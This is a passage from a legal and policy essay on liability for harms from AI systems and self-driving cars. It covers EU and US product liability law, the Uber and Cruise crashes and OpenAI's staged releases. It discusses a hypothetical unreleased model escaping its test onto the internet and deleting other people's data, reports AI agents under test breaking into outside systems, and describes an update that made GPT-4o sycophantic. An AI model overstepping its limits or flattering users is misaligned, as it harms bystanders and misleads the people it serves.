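General Motors learned that the power brakes on its 1953 Buicks could fail. It told its dealers to repair them when the cars came in for service, but it didn't tell the owners, and a car with failed brakes injured a mechanic. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), a Michigan court held that a maker that discovers a hidden danger soon after the sale has a duty to warn. An AI company that patches its model without telling users of the old version about the flaw acts in much the same way.

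Section 10 of the *Restatement* requires a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know of the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

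A company that hosts a chatbot will usually meet the middle two conditions easily, because its users have accounts and it can put a notice on their screens. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, may not know who is running it.

The duty to warn doesn't include a general duty to repair. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. These rules were written for goods that are expensive to bring back. A rule that requires only a warning is harder to defend when a repair takes a few hours of engineering and reaches everyone at once.

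If the company fixes the fault, an injured person generally can't use the fix to prove that the earlier version was defective. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of later safety measures as proof of negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule mainly aims to avoid punishing companies for making repairs. It also reflects doubt about what a repair proves, which the English judge Baron Bramwell expressed in 1869 when he mocked the idea that the world must have been foolish before because it grows wiser with age.

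The rule has limits that matter for software. It covers only measures taken after the injury. Suppose a company corrects a dangerous failure on its website in April but leaves its phone app unchanged until June. Rule 407 excludes the April fix from a case about a March injury, but not from a case about a phone user injured in May. It also doesn't exclude a tester's report from February describing the failure. Even in the March case, the claimant can use the fix to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it.

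California, where many AI companies are based, has gone further. Its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to forgo an improvement, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one case. That reasoning seems even stronger for AI, where leaving a known fault in place can injure thousands of people within days. But companies might stop recording why they changed a model, and those records help show how much harm the earlier versions did.

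### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

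The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, so neither the old law nor the new one would have covered products released on the 9th. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Many EU countries are late in writing the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Of the 27 member states, twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. With days left before the deadline, at least four countries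 were ready. The delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments, and an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a company. Courts in late countries will have to interpret the old law to fit the directive, as far as the old law's wording allows.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's design, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning, among other circumstances. The claimant need not prove carelessness or present an alternative design. An otherwise defective product remains defective even if it comes with a list of warnings, and a contract can't exclude liability to the injured person. A company therefore gains little by calling its chatbot a "preview" and asking users to accept the risk.

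The directive departs furthest from the time-of-sale rule when a maker keeps control of its product after release. Courts must then consider the moment when the product left the maker's control instead of the moment of release. The ability to supply updates counts as control, and the company behind a hosted chatbot may keep that ability until it shuts the service down.

The maker can ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from something within the maker's control, such as its software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. The table applies this to a hypothetical chatbot released in January 2027.

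| What goes wrong | Can the chatbot's maker rely on the defect having come later? |
|---|---|
| The January version was already defective | No, because the defect existed at release |
| An update in June makes the chatbot dangerous | No, because the maker supplied the update |
| In September, researchers publish a way to hijack the chatbot, and the maker doesn't issue the update needed to keep it safe | No, because the missing update was within the maker's control |
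| Another company retrains a copy without the maker's consent and sells it, and the retraining causes the defect | Probably yes, and the other company may be liable as the manufacturer of the new version |

The rule in the third row goes well beyond the American duty to warn. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that withholds a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm. If a user negligently fails to install an update, the court can reduce or refuse compensation.

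A substantial modification can turn the system into a new product. A modification is substantial if product safety rules treat it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, it must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increase the risk or change its nature. The change can come from an update or from the system's continued learning. Victims normally have ten years from release to start a claim, and a substantial modification restarts that period. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later modification or update could also bring a product released before the deadline under the new rules. Judging by the directive's text, a minor update shouldn't be enough.

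Under Article 7(3), a court can't find a product defective solely because a better version exists. This protects companies less than Rule 407 does, because a European court may still consider the better version alongside other evidence. It may also consider a recall.

These rules bring European law partway towards the cumulative standard, since a maker remains responsible for its system for as long as it controls it, even if the system was safe at release. But that responsibility begins only at release, and each claimant must still show a defect.

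### Proving a defect

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For an AI system, much of the evidence is in the company's test records. The European Union's directive therefore gives claimants a right to evidence and a set of presumptions, all of which the company can rebut.

Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or malfunctioned in an obvious way during foreseeable use. If the product is found defective and the damage is of a kind that its defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the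 defect caused the damage.

Article 10(4) contains the presumption most useful against AI companies. If a claimant still has excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, it is enough to show that the defect or link is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. Suppose a national court usually requires 90 percent certainty, and the evidence makes it only 65 percent sure of a defect. The claimant would ordinarily lose, but under the presumption wins unless the company can show that the system was not defective.

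A company's conduct before release can affect the judgment on its released product. If its testers found the failure and managers released the system anyway, a claimant may obtain the testers' report as evidence. The claim still doesn't cover harm that the testing itself caused to other people.

### Defects that nobody could have found

A company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This "development-risk defence" is the closest European equivalent to the American rule that a maker only has to guard against foreseeable risks.

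The test for the defence is the most advanced objective knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't plead that its own staff hadn't read the research. A chatbot company would find it hard to argue in 2027 that nobody could have known its system might invent a drug dose. The word "accessible" may matter in AI because much of the best knowledge is inside a few companies, and a rival's secret finding probably wouldn't defeat the defence. Under the directive's preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

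Continuing control narrows the defence further. Suppose a company releases a model in January with a flaw that no method can reveal until September, and the flaw injures one person in March and another in November. The company has a good defence against the March claim but a poor one against the November claim, since by then it could have found and corrected the flaw. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, so the company might reply that ignorance at release should be enough. However, the preamble's main explanation of the defence mentions only the period of control, which favours the second claimant.

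Countries can also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and can introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product if these are proportionate and in the public interest. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Someone harmed by an undiscoverable flaw could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

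Where the defence applies, the first people harmed by a defect nobody could have foreseen bear their own losses. A volunteer injured by an unforeseeable reaction in a European drug trial may have a claim on the trial's compensation scheme. It seems harsh to give less protection to a customer who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The usual reply is that companies can't insure against risks nobody can imagine, and would develop fewer new products if they were liable for such risks. Finland has long excluded the defence, so a country can do without it, but we can't infer from Finland's experience what would happen if every large market made the same choice.

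### When the model hasn't been released

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model, and a mistake in the set-up lets the model get onto the internet and delete data from other people's computers. The defence in Article 11(1)(a) of the directive fits this case closely, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

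Placing a product on the market means first supplying it, whether paid or free, for distribution, consumption or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. A free preview for a thousand users would therefore count, unlike a closed test, which supplies the product to no one. In a staged release, the directive applies once the first outside customer receives the product.

This distinction treats the two developers in the earlier example differently. A's 65 units of early harm came from a system in public use, so A is open to claims for any part that resulted from defects and is of a kind the directive covers. B caused 6 units in closed testing and can argue that it had not yet placed anything on the market. The distinction rewards the safer approach here, but it would reward the wrong developer if a closed test caused enough harm.

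A victim of the test would have to argue that the company had put the model into service. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. Putting into service means the first use in the Union, in the course of a commercial activity, of a product that wasn't already on the market. The preamble gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that people may use before any sale. If a factory builds a machine for its own production line and the machine injures a visitor, the factory can't avoid liability on the grounds that it never sold the machine.

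This argument is strong when a company uses an unreleased model to write its own code or run its own experiments, because that is ordinary commercial use, whatever the company plans to do with the model later. It is weaker when the company is only testing the model, since a company normally tests a machine to decide whether to put it into service. But the wording partly supports the victim, because the product liability directive's definition of putting into service, unlike the EU AI Act's, doesn't require the system to be used for its intended purpose. A court could decide that a business testing its future product is already using it commercially.

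Location may decide the case before any other question arises, because the use must take place in the Union. If a company runs its test in California and the model damages a computer in Munich, the company will argue that only the damage occurred in the Union. The victim could answer that the model was operating wherever it acted. The company's argument looks stronger on the current text, and many of the largest developers are American.

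Even if the victim overcomes these obstacles, the directive covers only some people and some losses. Only a natural person can claim, so a company, hospital trust or public agency cannot recover its own losses. The table shows how the directive would treat the main kinds of damage if the defence failed and the model was defective.

| Damage | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The model disables a hospital's equipment and a patient is injured | Yes, including medically recognised psychological injury |
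| It deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, unless the person can restore them at no cost |
| It ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses for work and at home | Yes, because the freelancer doesn't use it exclusively for work |
| It deletes the client files on that laptop | No, because they are professional data |
| It deletes a company's customer database | No, because the company isn't a natural person and the data are professional |
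| It copies private messages and publishes them | No, although data protection law may give a separate claim |
| It takes a shop offline and the shop loses a day's sales | No, because this is purely financial loss |

Most of the damage from a break-in at a company would be of the kinds in the bottom half of the table, which the directive doesn't cover. Victims would have to claim under other national law, without the directive's presumptions, and would usually have to prove fault. For the losses it does cover, the directive forbids any financial cap on liability, so governments couldn't give AI companies the sort of limit that nuclear operators have in the United States.

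In the United States, the *Restatement* applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Free samples count as distribution, but a model that has never left the company is hard to describe as sold or distributed. Anyone it harmed would have to sue for negligence, or perhaps under the stricter rule that some courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities.

### Two American proposals

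American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, because the traditional definition covers tangible goods. Lawsuits over chatbots are now raising this question, and two proposals would settle it by statute.

Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Because the bill applies familiar kinds of product defect to AI, it mostly keeps their focus on the product as supplied.

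The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers only general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without meaningful human control. It would treat each such model as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

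Under the model bill, courts would apply a state's existing rules on manufacture, design and warnings to decide whether an AI model was defective, but they would also have to consider specific evidence about the developer. One factor is whether testing before release was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". Courts would look at whether the developer searched for dangerous abilities, gave outside testers enough time and access, tested again after major changes, and recorded any decision to release despite known risks. Other factors include security against theft of the model and monitoring after release. The developer would have to keep its records for at least six years, and a court could count missing records against the developer.

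This would make a developer's conduct relevant to a judgment that is formally about the finished model. Developer B could cite its three years of closed testing in its defence, while Developer A would have to explain why it did so little before its first release. A company that followed the usual practice of its industry could still lose, as the tugboat owner without a radio did.

But the testing factor measures how well a company tested, not how much harm the tests caused. It may even encourage riskier tests, because one item on the list is whether the company checked its controls under realistic conditions "rather than only in laboratory or sandbox settings". A control that works only in a laboratory is of little use, but one that fails under realistic conditions can hurt a bystander. The security factors encourage safer tests, and a legislature adopting the bill would do well to add the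 protection of bystanders to them.

It is uncertain whether the bill would cover harm before release. The bill would apply whenever the model "was developed or released", does not expressly require a release, and includes companies that use a model themselves among the parties who can be liable. However, it leaves existing state product liability law in place, and that law normally requires a sale or some other distribution. A developer would raise that requirement in its defense, and one more sentence in the bill could settle the question.

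### The AI Liability Directive that Europe dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whom product liability leaves out. It would have applied to claims based on fault under national law, helping claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

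The withdrawal became controversial again after AI agents under test broke into outside systems. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026) that several members of the European Parliament now see a gap in the law, because the public and European businesses aren't fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. In a debate that October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act covering testing and development. As Stanciuc reports, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

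Kokalari's answer addresses prevention better than compensation. A regulator can fine a company under the AI Act, but a fine doesn't repay the firm whose database the model deleted. Bringing back the 2022 proposal would only partly meet van Sparrentak's request, because anyone harmed by a test would still have to prove that the developer was at fault. To give them the protection that a customer injured by a defective product already has, legislators would need to make developers liable without fault from the first test, and let businesses claim too.

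## Self-driving cars tested on public roads

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error causes over 90 percent of crashes. If self-driving cars become much safer than human drivers, each year of delay will lead to more deaths. But developers need to test them on public roads, where a mistake can kill someone who neither bought the car nor agreed to the test. This is one of the strongest cases for letting later safety make up for earlier harm, because the harm and the benefit can both be counted in road deaths and injuries.

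### A forecast of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They modelled the policies across 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two scenarios.

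| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when sales begin | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The gap is 520,000 lives, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all the modeled futures, and over the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports thousands of lives saved over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

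Part of the advantage comes from learning, because cars that drive more miles encounter more situations. The early cars in the model therefore improve while people use them. According to *The Enemy of Good*, waiting does as well in the long term only if cars can improve quickly without wide use, a condition the report describes as implausible.

All of this is a forecast. In the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that users supply their own assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, though RAND states that he had no influence on the work. Kalra thought that public anger over a crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right time to release the cars was probably between "just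 better than average" and "nearly perfect".

The early cars in this forecast are safer than human drivers. If each of their trips replaces one that a person would have driven, deaths fall from the first day, so there is no early harm to make up for. The forecast therefore supports selling a car slightly better than a human driver. Justifying tests of a car worse than a human driver requires a further argument that nobody can build the better car without exposing the public to the worse one.

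### How many miles a proof would take

A regulator applying the 10 percent threshold would have to know that a car had reached it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how much driving this would take. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death and C is the level of confidence required, the number of death-free miles needed is

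n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With a confidence level C of 95 percent and a probability R of 0.9999999891 of driving a mile without a death, the required test distance n is about 275 million miles. A car as dangerous as the average driver would be expected to cause three deaths over that distance and would have a 5 percent chance of causing none. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

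The test itself puts the public at risk, and the risk is greatest when the car is bad.

| Car's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the human rate | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Equal to the human rate | 3.0 | 5% |
| 20% below it | 2.4 | 9% |
| 90% below it | 0.3 | 74% |

A regulator could halt the test at the first death, as a drug trial's stopping rule might, but then a car that is 20 percent safer than human drivers would fail nine times out of ten. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 11 billion miles of driving would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement. By the same formula, detecting the 10 percent improvement required by RAND's early-release policy would take about 51 billion miles, or more than 2,000 years for a hundred cars. Nobody could use deaths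 to confirm that a car had passed that threshold until it was in wide use.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Under the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car is no worse than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also recommend simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and limited pilot schemes, but expect some uncertainty to remain however much a company tests before release.

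### The crash record so far

The largest published record comes from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. The company compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance on similar streets.

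| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. Waymo raised the human injury figures to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, but did not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

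The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, the fourth city studied, though Waymo's own figures, which run to 2026, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the record doesn't show how they would do elsewhere.

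The record provides much weaker evidence on deaths. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that the calculation requires, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding human driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where a driver was not at fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

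Growth can hide an improvement in safety. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell. A count of harm would penalise Waymo for growing, much as it penalised Developer A for having more customers.

Waymo's results also cast doubt on part of RAND's forecast. Its cars have come close to the "nearly perfect" level on city streets after driving about 0.009% of the distance Americans drive in a year. They have improved quickly without being widely used, which *The Enemy of Good* considered implausible. The case for releasing barely adequate cars so that they can improve is therefore weaker than it looked in 2017, although there is a strong case for releasing today's Waymo cars more widely.

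### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, as Millar and Heppner pointed out, but this was one failure among many. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

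The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and the car gave its safety driver no warning during the pause. By then a collision was unavoidable, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of one. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

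The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. The other factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

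Uber had made such a lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the staff in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rules, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

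Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Hers was the only criminal conviction, though she had the least say in how Uber ran its tests. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. If the family had gone to trial, federal law would have barred them from using the NTSB's report as evidence.

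### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

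Cruise's staff met officials the next day but did not tell them about the dragging. The staff tried to show a full video of the crash, but a law firm that later investigated for Cruise found that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

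On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to correct their software. It later paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case over its false report. Press reports put its settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi service.

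The three official penalties against Cruise total about $2.1 million, and all were for concealing information, not for the injury. Losing its permits hurt the company far more than the penalties did.

### Can the lives saved offset the harm?

The argument for accepting early harm has three premises: that developers can't learn to make cars safe without exposing the public to immature ones, that the finished cars will save many more lives than are lost in testing, and that there is no safer way to learn.

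If all three premises are true, then on the RAND figures each year of delay leads to 26,000 deaths, and a company with a 10 percent chance of bringing the whole transition forward by one month would save about 217 lives on average. One death in Tempe looks small by comparison, but the same reasoning would excuse 216 deaths, so the premises need close examination.

Developers learn from testing on public roads because they encounter situations there that no engineer would think to simulate, and Kalra and Paddock regard extensive road testing as essential. But developers can learn from these tests without the car hitting anyone. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can use the recorded data to work out what the car would have done, so they can learn from a near miss much of what they would learn from a collision.

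Uber could already have known most of what Herzberg's death revealed. It used motorised dummies to train its drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and the drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The Cruise crash was harder to foresee and probably taught engineers more. But other companies and regulators can learn from an accident only if the company involved describes it honestly.

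Waymo's injury record gives good support to the second premise, that the lives saved are real. Its cars have been in about 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been. But they must have saved few lives so far, since average American drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of lives in the forecast have yet to be saved, and most depend on the cars doing equally well on other kinds of road.

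Waymo's fleet also produced the safety gains. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors closed Cruise's taxi service, so neither company produced the safe fleet meant to justify its early harm. One could credit the whole industry, because engineers change jobs and companies learn from each other's failures. But the crash in Tempe delayed Uber's own progress. The company stopped road tests for nine months, then resumed them on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour.

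The third premise fails clearly in Uber's case. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had switched that system off partly because its radar and Volvo's interfered with each other. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radar so that both systems could run together. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away.

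These precautions would have made testing slower or more expensive but wouldn't have stopped it, so the fair comparison is between careful and careless testing. Most of the 217 lives in the calculation above would be saved by either. To justify removing the second person, Uber would have had to show that the extra cars on the road would save more lives than the extra risk would take. Saving lives in the future can justify some of the risk that remains after a company has taken reasonable precautions, but not a death that cheap precautions would probably have prevented.

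### Bystanders who never agreed

Even when the expected benefits of testing outweigh the harms, the people who bear the risk may not be the people who benefit. Herzberg had not agreed to be part of the test. Uber had stopped giving rides in its test cars four months earlier, so the car had no passenger, and the drive added risk without replacing another journey. The NTSB recorded that Herzberg had no home address, and she was unlikely to be among the first robotaxi customers.

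A drug company normally needs consent from the people in its trials, but a company can test self-driving cars around pedestrians without asking them. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) argues that no meaningful difference justifies protecting people in scientific studies but not people whom companies expose to similar tests. This gap also lets organisations avoid the stricter rules by choosing who formally runs the research. But medical rules don't transfer easily to public roads. A pedestrian can withdraw from a test on the street outside her home only by staying indoors, and Mollen accepts in *Prototype Ethics* (2025) that public tests would have to change severely to respect informed consent or the right to withdraw.

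One reply is that nobody consents to human drivers either. Road users tolerate learners, who are more dangerous than experienced drivers, because people can't become experienced drivers any other way. If a self-driving car is safer than the driver it replaces, a bystander's risk falls, and it is hard to see why she should be able to refuse. This is a good defence of Waymo's present fleet. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger, but the defence still holds. Even if every passenger mile requires a second, empty one, Waymo's injury crashes per passenger mile are about 36 percent of the rate for a human driver who makes no empty trips.

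Uber can't rely on this defence. Its cars had driven the 11-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. At the average driver's rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.006, and only 0.06 even if Uber's whole programme had covered ten times as many miles. One death isn't enough to establish a rate, but it suggests the tests were unlikely to be as safe as ordinary driving.

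Permits can partly substitute for consent, because a public authority can weigh the risk for people who can't be asked individually. They work only if the authority examines the tests. Arizona required no application from Uber, and its governor suspended the company's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. The NTSB recommended that the state require a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit. California already had a permit system, so it could take Cruise off the road within weeks.

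Compensation can distribute the burden of testing more fairly, though it does little for someone who is killed. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, but an injured person may still have to prove fault or negotiate a private settlement. Automatic payment would give bystanders the protection that some European countries give to volunteers in clinical trials, who, unlike bystanders, agreed to the risk.

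Restricting where and how fast test cars drive reduces the harm directly. A car at 45 miles an hour, the top speed of Uber's tests before the crash, carries more than three times the energy of one at 25. But a small test area concentrates the risk on the people who live there, even though everyone shares the benefit. Simulation puts no bystanders at risk, so it should come first, though it can't include dangers its designers haven't imagined.

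The fairest rule would probably judge the car and its safeguards together. An immature car with an attentive driver, working emergency brakes and a low speed limit may be no more dangerous than ordinary traffic. Its tests would then add no risk per mile for lives saved later to offset. Regulators could check this from injuries, though not from deaths. Human drivers would be expected to cause about three reported injuries over 4 million miles, so a test programme that caused 15 over that distance would stand out long before it had driven 275 million miles.

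## Chatbots released early and corrected in use

Staged release suits hosted chatbots because the company can correct them for every user at once. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this approach iterative deployment. It argues that some failures appear only when very large numbers of people use a system, and that society needs time to adapt to each new ability before a stronger one arrives.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

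OpenAI first tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and in between it worked with outside researchers to look for misuse. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had good reason to go slowly, because anyone could download GPT-2 and the company could never take a version back.

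OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 as a "research preview". This release was different because the model stayed on the company's computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and write rules for it. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI said its caution over GPT-2 reflected an older view that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. It argued that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

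Anthropic, a rival developer, trained an early version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Holding a model back gives society more time only while competitors hold back too. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

The argument that early release gives institutions time to adapt depends on how quickly people start using the technology. Even gradual improvements leave institutions little time if hundreds of millions of people adopt each one at once. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, less than three years after its launch. At the end of 2026, American courts were still arguing over whether it counts as a product.

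### The update that flattered users

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, is the best-documented case of a company correcting a chatbot in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, its replies validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

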